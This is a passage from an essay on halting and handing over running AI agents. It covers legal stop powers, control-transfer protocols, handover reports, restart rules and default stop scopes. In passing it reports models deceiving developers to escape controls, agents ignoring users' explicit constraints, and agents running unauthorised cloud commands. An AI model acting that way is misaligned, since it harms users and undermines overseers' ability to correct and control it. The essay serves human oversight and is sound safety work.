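The limited reach of the seven laws is a bigger problem. Only the EU's Act, one of the Korean acts and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a system in operation. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to respond to a serious incident, if necessary by suspending the system, and lets state agencies demand a suspension too. The other four laws act on a service or its use. For example, California's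 law requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label AI-made content, but the system continues to run for everyone else. None of the seven laws covers the servers, processors or power supply an agent runs on.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button but gives no public authority the power to press it. A company that uses such a system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system poses a risk, and must then inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. The provider's duties can also move to a firm with less control over the system. A company that puts its own name on another firm's high-risk system becomes the provider, even though the original firm may still run the underlying model. The original firm must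 still cooperate and provide technical access, but the Act ties these duties mainly to showing that the system meets legal requirements.

Perez examined the policies of the frontier developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as they stood before OpenAI's Control Room appeared, and none provided for halting a model already running. Control Room gives OpenAI that ability for its research, but OpenAI built this internal tool voluntarily, and announcing it doesn't oblige the company to keep it.

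### The American bills

No AI law in the United States lets an official halt a running system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. Neither law gives anyone the power to interrupt the model. An executive order on AI security from June 2026 doesn't specify who may order a halt. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary and doesn't mention halting.

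An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely, including its training and every modified version under their control. It would have extended the requirement to operators of computing clusters. Unusually, developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could itself do harm by disrupting critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

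Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House in July 2026. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer didn't intend, according to a report on the website of Lieu's office. Developers above certain levels of computing power and revenue would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to preserve the model and its operating records when the department ordered a stop. The bill went to a House subcommittee and had not become law by 4 October 2026.

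The bill would let a public authority order the kind of stop that Control Room performs, with the same limit. Perez notes that the bill doesn't say in what order to apply its four measures, and that none of them covers the servers, the processors or the power supply. If the department ordered a developer to stop a model that the account-closing agent was using, the agent would get no further output. But the company's harness would keep running, and the refund would still be in doubt. The contractor's helper would also keep exporting the customer's data, because it uses another provider's model.

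## What human takeover and restart must guarantee

Stopping a run doesn't make anyone responsible for the work it leaves behind. In the account closure, someone still has to find out whether the refund went through and decide what to do about the subscription. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interruption, which lets a user pause or stop an agent, from takeover, which lets the user work on the task directly. In a web browser, for example, the user might stop the agent and click through the remaining pages by hand.

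A takeover needs a stronger guarantee than a halt. A halt must ensure that the old run has no further effects. A takeover must also ensure that only one person can act on the task, and that this person knows when their exclusive control begins. The system must therefore block the stopped agent as well as any second agent, forgotten timer or colleague who has opened the same account.

### Two controllers at once

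Suppose the agent was closing the wrong customer's account, and the clerk starts to repair it while a helper that the stop command didn't halt is still running. The clerk reinstates the subscription. The helper, still working to close the account, finds the active subscription and cancels it. The clerk assumes the first attempt failed and reinstates the subscription again. If the company charges a fee for each reinstatement, the customer pays twice, and the helper may still cancel the subscription again.

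The clerk would have restored the subscription in one attempt if the agent had not been running. The agent alone would have closed the wrong account, but its ledger would match the result, so someone could work out what to repair. When both act, the customer may still suffer the agent's mistake, and neither the clerk's notes nor the ledger is enough to explain the account's state.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial control rooms, describes operators who take over after a long period of only watching. When the plant behaves oddly, they can't easily tell whether it is faulty or they misjudged their own last action, even when no one else is controlling the plant. With a second controller, that controller's actions become another possible cause.

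People and agents can still share a task by taking turns, provided that only one of them holds control at any moment.

### Transferring control

A harness can transfer control in five steps:

1. Stop the run and its helpers.
2. Withdraw the agent's write access to the account, in case some part of the run has survived.
3. Give control of the task to one named person, and record a new control number that is one higher than the last.
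4. Refuse every command on the task that carries an older number, or none.
5. Give the person a report on the state of the work.

The control number works like a fencing token, but it belongs to the task, not to a single run. Khan's gate rejects the effects of a stopped run, but it would accept a new run that another clerk started on the same account a minute later. The control number lets the systems reject that run too, because the run doesn't have the current one.

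A tool has to check that the agent still has permission when each action takes effect. The site tianpan.co recommends that the tool first prepare an action, for example by composing an email, and then check permission just before committing the action. If someone has withdrawn permission in the meantime, the tool discards the email.

Software also needs a rule for how long control lasts. Joshi describes two ways to ensure that only one program writes to a chat's log, and either could apply to a takeover. A lock records its holder and lasts until the holder releases it or someone takes it over, while a lease expires after a set time. A lock suits a person better, because a lease could run out while the clerk is on the phone to the customer. But the clerk may also go home ill, so a supervisor must be able to reassign control under a new number. Control should not return to the agent by default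 in either case.

The person who takes over may not be the one who pressed stop, so they should accept control explicitly. Until they do, the fixed program that brings the work to its holding state has control, under its own number. The program must finish or give up before the clerk's number takes effect. Otherwise, two controllers would again be active at once, the clerk and the program.

The clerk's screen should show "you have control" only after every system that checks the numbers has confirmed the new one. The payment provider doesn't check them, so the report has to mention that a refund request sent before the transfer may still reach the provider.

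### How quickly people can take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking control from automated cars, with 4,556 participants in total. In each, the car drove itself until an alert or a hazard required the driver to brake, steer or press a button. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

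In studies that compared two conditions directly, drivers took 1.33 seconds longer to take control when holding a device such as a phone, and were 1.00 second faster at their second takeover than at their first. They also took 1.35 seconds longer when the situation left them more time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers use the extra time to check their mirrors and adjust their position.

Nearly all these studies used driving simulators, and they measured how soon drivers acted, not whether they did the right thing. In some of them, drivers under pressure reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously. The averages also leave out drivers who never reacted. A clerk has to understand a half-closed account before doing anything useful, so 2.72 seconds can't be a target for office software. The benefit of practice seems more likely to carry over to office work, which is a reason to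 let clerks rehearse a takeover before they need one.

The control rooms Bainbridge describes are a closer comparison. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act without that knowledge. People who only watch a machine also lose the skill to do its job, yet they usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than normal. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She draws on other people's studies and experience in industry, and doesn't test these remedies. The company in the example could similarly have clerks close a few accounts by hand every week.

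Bainbridge also recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap, and manual shutdown only where it is safe to wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. A company can apply this to agents by separating the stop from the takeover. The harness ends the run at once, and the holding state must stay harmless until the clerk understands the account, which could take half an hour.

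*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 20 participants each used a browser agent for ten set tasks and ten of their own. They could pause the agent, act themselves and hand control back. Participants performed an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps themselves on the set tasks, and 0.9 of 7.0 on their own tasks. The paper also gives a total of 1,476 human steps, about three times what these averages imply, so the counts need some caution. Participants stepped in because the agent had made a mistake or got stuck, had misunderstood their preferences, or couldn't handle a page. Some took over early to prevent a mistake they might not be able to undo.

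The researchers sorted the participants into four groups by behaviour. One group rarely stepped in. Another stepped in often and alternated with the agent, and a third made brief corrections and consistently returned control. The fourth stepped in seldom and late, and then usually kept control. Twenty people are too few to show how common each habit is, and the researchers chose the number of groups themselves. But the groups differ enough that software shouldn't assume someone who pauses while typing wants the agent to continue. The researchers also trained models to predict when a person would step in. The best scored about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed interventions and false alarms. People therefore need a takeover button that works at any time, even if the agent sometimes offers them control.

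### The handover report

Someone who takes over late inherits many finished steps but has seen few of them closely. The report has to quickly give that person what Bainbridge's operators learned by arriving early. According to tianpan.co, it should list what the agent did before the stop, what the stop interrupted, what is still on its way and what the user can undo. The harness should compile the report from its ledger and the other systems' records.

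An entry marked "unknown" is of little use unless the clerk can resolve it, so the report should also give a way to check each item.

| Part of the work | State | How to check it | What the clerk can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Done: cancelled | Look up the account in the subscription system | Reinstate it |
| Refund of £120 | Unknown: request sent, no answer | Ask the provider, quoting the request's key, and ask again the next day if it finds nothing | Wait before paying or reclaiming anything |
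| Data export | Interrupted: partial file, private | Compare the number of records in the file with the account | Delete the file or start again |
| Email to the customer | Not done | Search the mail server's log | Write a new one if necessary |
| Deletion of the stored data | Not done | Count the records in the database | Leave the data alone for now |

The real screen should show the unknown refund first, because a hasty clerk can do the most damage there. The report should also show who has control and when they took it.

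A company could test its reports with the method of *Handoff Debt* (2026), which studies coding agents that take over each other's unfinished tasks. The study keeps the saved code the same and varies only the notes that the next agent receives. The company could similarly give several clerks the same half-closed account with different reports, then compare how long they take and how many pay the refund twice.

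### When commands collide

People and programs may send commands before they learn that someone else has taken over. A supervisor may approve the export of payment details just after the clerk presses stop, for example. The software needs a fixed order of precedence, from strongest to weakest:

1. A stop
2. A refusal or a withdrawal of permission
3. An instruction from the person who holds control
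4. An approval from anyone else
5. A call from the agent, a retry or a timer

A stop ends only automated work, so the person in control can still act. It overrides an approval, even an earlier one, unless the effect has already passed its commit point. Without this rule, the result would depend on which click reached the server a fraction of a second earlier.

Wrongly allowing the export is also worse than wrongly blocking it, because the supervisor can request a blocked export again in a minute, while exported payment details may be impossible to recall. And the supervisor approved the export as part of a plan that has since ended, and may not know about the stop. For the same reasons, a junior clerk's stop should override a supervisor's approval, and a supervisor who disagrees can start a new run.

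A resume command should identify the stop it lifts. Otherwise, a click meant to end a short pause could cancel a full stop that a colleague issued a moment before.

Older permissions can cause the same trouble as late ones. Joshi's catalogue lists a fault in which an old "always allow" overrides a newer prohibition. The suggested test tries every combination of rules and answers to confirm that the strictest refusal always takes precedence. The catalogue requires the harness to apply prohibitions before it consults any approval or automatic check, and no later check may turn a refusal into permission. Crewroom passed tests of the second rule but did not meet the first.

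The harness should also keep any messages still waiting in the queue when the clerk presses stop, and ask the clerk what to do with them. Joshi recommends that a message typed while the agent is working reach the model exactly once, even if the harness restarts in between. That is sensible in normal work, but after a stop, delivering a message such as "then delete the old invoices" would set the agent working again.

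### Restarting after a stop

On industrial machines, releasing an emergency stop must not set the machine moving. It only makes a restart possible, and someone must then give a separate start command. Similarly, when power returns after a cut, large electric motors often stay off until someone resets their circuit breakers. For machines that a person controls on foot, the European Union's machinery rules also forbid any movement while the engine is starting.

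Restarting an agent should take two actions, one to clear the stop and another to start the work. Closing the stop notice, rebooting the server or installing an update should leave the agent idle.

Crash recovery can break this rule because it looks for unfinished work, which includes stopped runs. Joshi's catalogue includes an example, in which a leftover crash marker restarts work that a person ended. To prevent this, the harness can record why each run ended and let the recovery program continue only those that crashed. If a run was both stopped by a person and interrupted by a crash, it should stay stopped. If no reason was recorded, the program should ask a person.

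In Joshi's card on resuming after a crash, the harness searches its log for calls that have no result. It then either gives the model "outcome unknown, check before repeating" as a stand-in result or keeps the conversation paused until a person has determined what happened.

The stand-in result works only if the model follows the advice. That is adequate for reading a file, where a repeat does no harm, but for a refund, refusing to continue is safer. Joshi's harness hands each log entry to the operating system without forcing it onto the disk, so the log survives if the program is killed but may lose its last entries in a power cut. A harness that pays refunds should force the entry onto the disk before sending the request.

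A complete checkpoint can still contain an outdated plan. While the agent was idle, the customer may have phoned to keep the subscription, or another clerk may have paid the refund by hand. Before the agent restarts, the harness should reread the account and have someone approve the remaining steps based on its current state. Permissions may have changed as well, so earlier approvals should not carry over.

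Agents can have difficulty resuming work even when all of it is still there. *Switch-SWE* (2026) compared coding agents that worked without interruption with agents that switched between unfinished tasks in the same collection of code. Switching reduced the rate of solved tasks by an average of 11.5% across seven combinations of model and agent software. The saved code alone was evidently not enough for the agents to continue reliably. For a short job like an account closure, starting over with a new plan may be safer than resuming the old run.

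### What to tell the agent about the stop

The model in a stopped run doesn't need to be told about the stop, since the harness sends it no more requests. But the clerk may later give part of the work back to an agent, which then reads the run's record. If the record doesn't mention the stop, nothing in it explains why the refund has no result, and the agent may treat the payment as successful or try it again.

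Joshi recommends different wording for a call that nobody refused, one that did not run, one that did not finish, and one that another agent stopped. Harness messages can mix up these cases. In one example on Joshi's list, a stop closes an open approval request, and the harness sends the model the message "denied, do not retry". In the account closure, that message would lead the next agent to treat the export as forbidden by the supervisor, who never answered the request.

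The record should also include what the clerk has done since the stop. If it shows only the cancellation, the agent might try to finish closing an account that the clerk has just restored. Even with a full record, the systems have to check the control number.

### The clerk takes over

In the account closure, the agent's run holds control number 1. At 10:00:05 the clerk realises that the agent has the wrong customer and presses stop. The harness ends the run, withdraws its write access and gives control number 2 to the program that brings the account to its holding state. The program keeps the partial export private and queries the payment provider about the refund, but the provider finds no record of it. Two minutes later the program reaches its time limit and ends.

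The clerk reads the report and accepts control at 10:05 under number 3. At 10:10 a colleague who hasn't heard about the mistake starts another agent to finish closing the account. The subscription system rejects the new agent's commands because its run doesn't hold number 3. The colleague's screen shows that the clerk holds it.

The clerk reinstates the subscription and deletes the partial file. The provider has no way to cancel the refund request's key, so the clerk makes a note to check again. The next morning the provider's records show that it paid the £120, and the clerk writes to the customer to explain the error and ask for the money back.

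The clerk doesn't have to keep control of the whole account until the customer repays the money. The clerk assigns the debt to a named colleague in the accounts department and releases the account. The software raises the control number to 4 without giving it to anyone, so a command from a browser tab the clerk forgot to close will fail too. The customer who did ask to leave still has an open account. The clerk starts a new run to close it, and that run reads the right account and makes its own plan.

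## Which stop should be the default

A clerk who finds the wrong customer's name wants the whole workflow to end, while a clerk who only dislikes the amount of a refund wants to stop much less of it. A company could provide separate commands for the two cases, as several programs do. It still has to decide what the plain stop button or a typed "stop" does, since people tend to use these in a hurry and without having read the list of commands.

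### Three Unix signals

Unix and related operating systems, such as Linux, let a user end a running program by sending it a signal. The free-software project GNU documents what each signal does.

| Signal | How a user sends it | What the program may do | What the user can count on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGINT (interrupt) | Ctrl-C | Tidy up first, or ignore it | The program gets a request to end |
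| SIGTERM (terminate) | The command `kill` | Tidy up first, or ignore it | The program gets a request to end |
| SIGKILL (kill) | The command `kill`, naming this signal | Nothing | The program ends at once |

A well-written program responds to SIGINT (sent by Ctrl-C) or SIGTERM by saving its state, deleting its temporary files, and exiting. GNU recommends SIGKILL only as a last resort, after a milder signal has failed, and a user who starts with it loses whatever the program would have saved. If SIGKILL fails too, the operating system is at fault. A program can ignore Ctrl-C, so a user who presses it and walks away may leave the program running.

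Another signal, SIGQUIT, is for investigating a fault. It leaves a copy of the program's memory, and GNU suggests that programs keep their temporary files when they receive it so the user can examine them. An agent's harness should likewise keep the ledger and any partial files after a stop.

These signals differ in force but not in scope. SIGKILL is more forceful than SIGINT, but it doesn't necessarily reach programs that its target has started. In some of Joshi's runs, such programs kept running after the harness had exited. A clerk should only have to choose how much to stop, not how forcefully, because the harness can move from a request to exit to a kill by itself.

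### Four scopes in one product

Nomotic's *Interrupt Authority* describes software for controlling agents that offers four scopes. The last column applies them to the account closure.

| Scope | What it stops | In the account closure |
|---|---|---|
| Action | One running action | The refund, but not the email or the deletion |
| Agent | Every action by one agent | The main agent's calls, but not the helper's export |
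| Workflow | The workflow and its child actions | The whole closure, with the export if the software recorded it as a child |
| Global | Everything | Every other customer's closure too |

The software keeps a reference to each running action and uses it to deliver the interruption. A long action must itself check for the interruption, so even a global stop is partly cooperative. If a stop is too narrow, somebody has to notice and issue a wider one.

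The scopes don't always fit inside each other. If the export helper is also preparing a file for a second customer, an agent-level stop on the helper needlessly ends that export along with the first, but still lets the main agent delete the first customer's data.

Nomotic also lets a programmer register a rollback function, which runs when someone interrupts the action. That works for deleting a partial file, but not for reclaiming a refund that may or may not have gone through.

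Helix Agents' *Interrupt and Resume* describes a framework whose stop commands differ in whether the work can continue. An interrupt saves the agent's state for later, while an abort ends the agent permanently, so a user who picks abort by mistake can't resume. Until version 7, an interrupt could fail with an error if the agent wasn't running in the process that received the command. The framework now writes the request to stored state instead of relying on one process's memory.

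### Picking the wrong one

A stop that is too wide is usually easy to notice because it halts work that someone wanted, while one that is too narrow can appear to have worked. For example, a clerk might stop a refund and see the screen confirm it, but a few seconds later the agent emails the wrong customer because the stop did not cover the rest of the workflow.

There may also be no single wrong action for the clerk to name. In Nomotic's example, an agent reads a customer's record, looks up the payment history and exports the data. Each action is reasonable by itself, but together they extract data without authorisation. If the clerk stops only the export, the agent still has the records it has read and a reason to try exporting them another way.

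People who supervise agents may not have looked closely at the individual actions either. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, and developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not significantly less likely to do so. Someone who approves actions out of habit will find it hard to say which one went wrong.

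Similar command names add to the problem. In OpenClaw, the email agent from the earlier example, "/stop" in a chat ends the agent's current session, while "openclaw gateway stop" shuts down the program that connects the agent to its chats. According to the how-to site All Things How, users commonly confuse the two when a run seems to hang.

### What each mistake costs

A simple comparison shows when stopping the whole chain is worth it. The figures here are an illustration, not measurements. Let q be the chance that the rest of the plan is faulty, R the damage if a faulty plan continues, and L the loss from ending a sound one. Letting the plan continue costs qR on average, and ending it costs (1 − q)L. Ending it is therefore better when

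qR > (1 − q)L, or equivalently q > L / (R + L)

If R is £5,000 and L is £200, the threshold is 200 / 5,200, about 3.8%, so the clerk should end the plan even if it is probably fine. If the two values are swapped, the threshold is about 96.2%, and the clerk should end the plan only when almost certain it is wrong.

For choosing a default, q has to be the chance of a fault given that somebody has pressed stop. Most plans may be sound, but q is higher than the share of all plans that go wrong because people don't press stop at random.

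The formula treats the rest of the plan as a single block. A finer stop can do better if the steps are independent. Suppose that two steps have yet to run, the first worth +5 and the second −3:

| | Run both | Stop only the second | Stop both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 2 | **5** | 0 |
| First step worth −10 without the second | **2** | −10 | 0 |

When the steps are independent, stopping only the second keeps the good first step and yields 5, compared with 2 for running the whole chain. In the second row, the same command does harm. For example, stopping an agent after it cancels a subscription but before it pays the refund can save the company money while harming the customer.

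A person in a hurry often doesn't know which row applies. If p is the chance that the steps depend on each other in this way, stopping only the second step is worth 5 − 15p on average. This is better than running both steps only if p is below 20%, and better than stopping both only if p is below about 33%. A narrow stop therefore suits someone who knows the plan well. Software that records which steps depend on which could also warn the clerk before carrying out a narrow stop.

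### What people want when they interrupt

Nobody appears to have measured q directly, but several studies of programmers give an idea of it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from public software projects. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. They pushed back after 45.7% of turns, for example with a correction or a failure report.

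That may be because there is rarely time to interrupt. The median turn in these sessions lasted about 20 seconds, although the longest 0.1% ran for 55 minutes or more. Interrupting may instead be too disruptive, and the data can't distinguish between the two explanations. Developers had to opt in to the logging, so early adopters are overrepresented in the sample.

In most of these sessions, the users don't seem to have wanted a different goal. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to classify the sessions and found that the most common type of user kept a stable goal and corrected the details. Users changed their goal midway in at most 8% of sessions. But a stop that throws work away has a real drawback, even in programming. When the researchers read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings, one of the most common problems was an interruption that ended the session before the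 agent had produced anything useful.

The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues described larger faults. When asked why they intervene, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% cited a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% cited changes beyond the request. Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. A wrong direction usually affects more than one step. The percentages are shares of developers, who could choose several reasons, so they don't show how often each reason occurs. The sample wasn't representative, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing careless, duplicate and automated ones.

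Anthropic's figures, given earlier, fit both accounts, because a correction could concern a single line of code or the whole approach. The five reasons listed in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* account for only 68% of interruptions, so nearly a third had some other cause. A cautious estimate would count only the 17% in which the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much as signs of a faulty plan. Even that is far above the 3.8% threshold, and no plausible reading of the data puts the share as high as 96.2%.

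After a narrow stop, the model also has to adapt the rest of its plan to the correction. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests this by having simulated users interrupt agents once or several times during long tasks on websites. Even powerful models had difficulty handling the interruptions effectively and efficiently.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20,574 coding sessions, some from an earlier version of SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. The agent had violated an explicit constraint in 38% of these episodes, and in 49% of those involving command-line agents. A correction after a narrow stop is another such constraint, and the agent may ignore it too.

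### Code, money and machinery

The studies mostly concern programming, where mistakes tend to do little lasting damage. Tang and colleagues found that in 90.5% of the episodes, the developer wasted effort and lost trust, but no system was irreversibly damaged. This figure is approximate, because a language model rated the severity and its ratings matched those of human experts in only 64% of the cases they checked. If an agent edits a separate copy of the code, the developer can discard the copy, which makes R small. L is usually small too, because most turns are short. When both are small, the choice of default matters little.

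The threshold can be high for a long job. Suppose an agent has spent a day converting a large program, and the only record of its progress is in a conversation that a stop would delete. L might be £5,000 and R £200, which is the case with the 96.2% threshold. The threshold is that high largely because the software doesn't save the agent's progress elsewhere. If the harness saves the conversation and the files, so that restarting costs only £50, L falls to £50 and the threshold falls to 50 / 250, or 20%. A company should try to make long jobs cheap to resume before choosing a narrow default to protect them.

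The copy must also be the only thing the agent can change. Some agents in Tang and colleagues' sessions ran unauthorised commands on cloud systems, putting users' data at risk. An agent with that kind of access belongs in the next group, whatever its task is called.

When an agent moves money, R is often much larger than L. With a 17% chance of a fault and the original figures, continuing costs £850 on average and ending the plan costs £166. Payments also often come in interdependent pairs, so a stop that halts only part of the plan is riskier. The default should end the whole plan, and the fixed program described earlier can then bring the work to a holding state.

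With equipment, the halt itself can do damage, as when a robot arm loses power and drops its load. If a halt costs H whether or not the plan is sound, ending the plan is better only when

qR > (1 − q)L + H

With H at £1,000 and the other values unchanged, the threshold rises from 3.8% to about 23%. This is a reason to reduce H rather than to let the plan continue. The default can still cancel every planned movement, but it should first bring the machine to a controlled stop, as some stop categories for industrial machines specify.

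### What plain "stop" should mean

The comparison favours a rule that gives an unqualified "stop" the widest scope and requires anyone who wants to stop less to specify what should stop. Some agents already follow a version of this rule. In OpenClaw, "/stop" ends the work of the whole chat session and clears its queues, while a stop that names a run cancels only that run and the agents descended from it. OpenClaw's *Agent coordination* explains that to end one helper, a user has to identify it by number with the command "/subagents kill". GoClaw's *Channel Commands* lists a plain "/stop" that ends all of an agent's running tasks.

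An agent's stop command can halt the whole workflow by default and still begin gently. In Unix, plain `kill` sends the mild SIGTERM unless the user specifies the harsher SIGKILL. That default is compatible with a workflow-wide stop because it concerns force rather than scope.

The rule goes too far if taken literally, though. Nomotic's widest scope is global, and a clerk who notices one wrong name shouldn't halt every agent in the company. Even OpenClaw's session-wide stop may end two unrelated jobs running in the same chat. A better default is to stop the whole run and everything started for it. Stopping a single action or stopping every agent would then each need its own named command, and the company could reserve the global one for a few trained people.

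The best argument against stopping the whole workflow by default is that most interruptions in programming seem to be corrections, and developers who expect to lose the plan may not press the stop button. The harness can avoid this problem by stopping everything immediately and then asking how much to cancel. It keeps the record of the run and shows what has happened and what was still planned. The developer can then type a correction, and the harness starts a new run with the steps that are still valid. Because the work continues in the new run, this also satisfies the Singapore principle that people should be able to redirect an agent without ending the workflow.

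The delay lasts seconds if the person is watching, but it may last all night if they have left. An overnight delay is tolerable for most office work, and for an urgent task the company can name a second person to ask.

A message such as "stop, that's the wrong inbox" still needs its own rule, because the person might want to end the run or correct one step, and a harness can't reliably determine which. Holding the run and asking does little harm if the person only wanted a correction. If nobody answers, the run should stay stopped.
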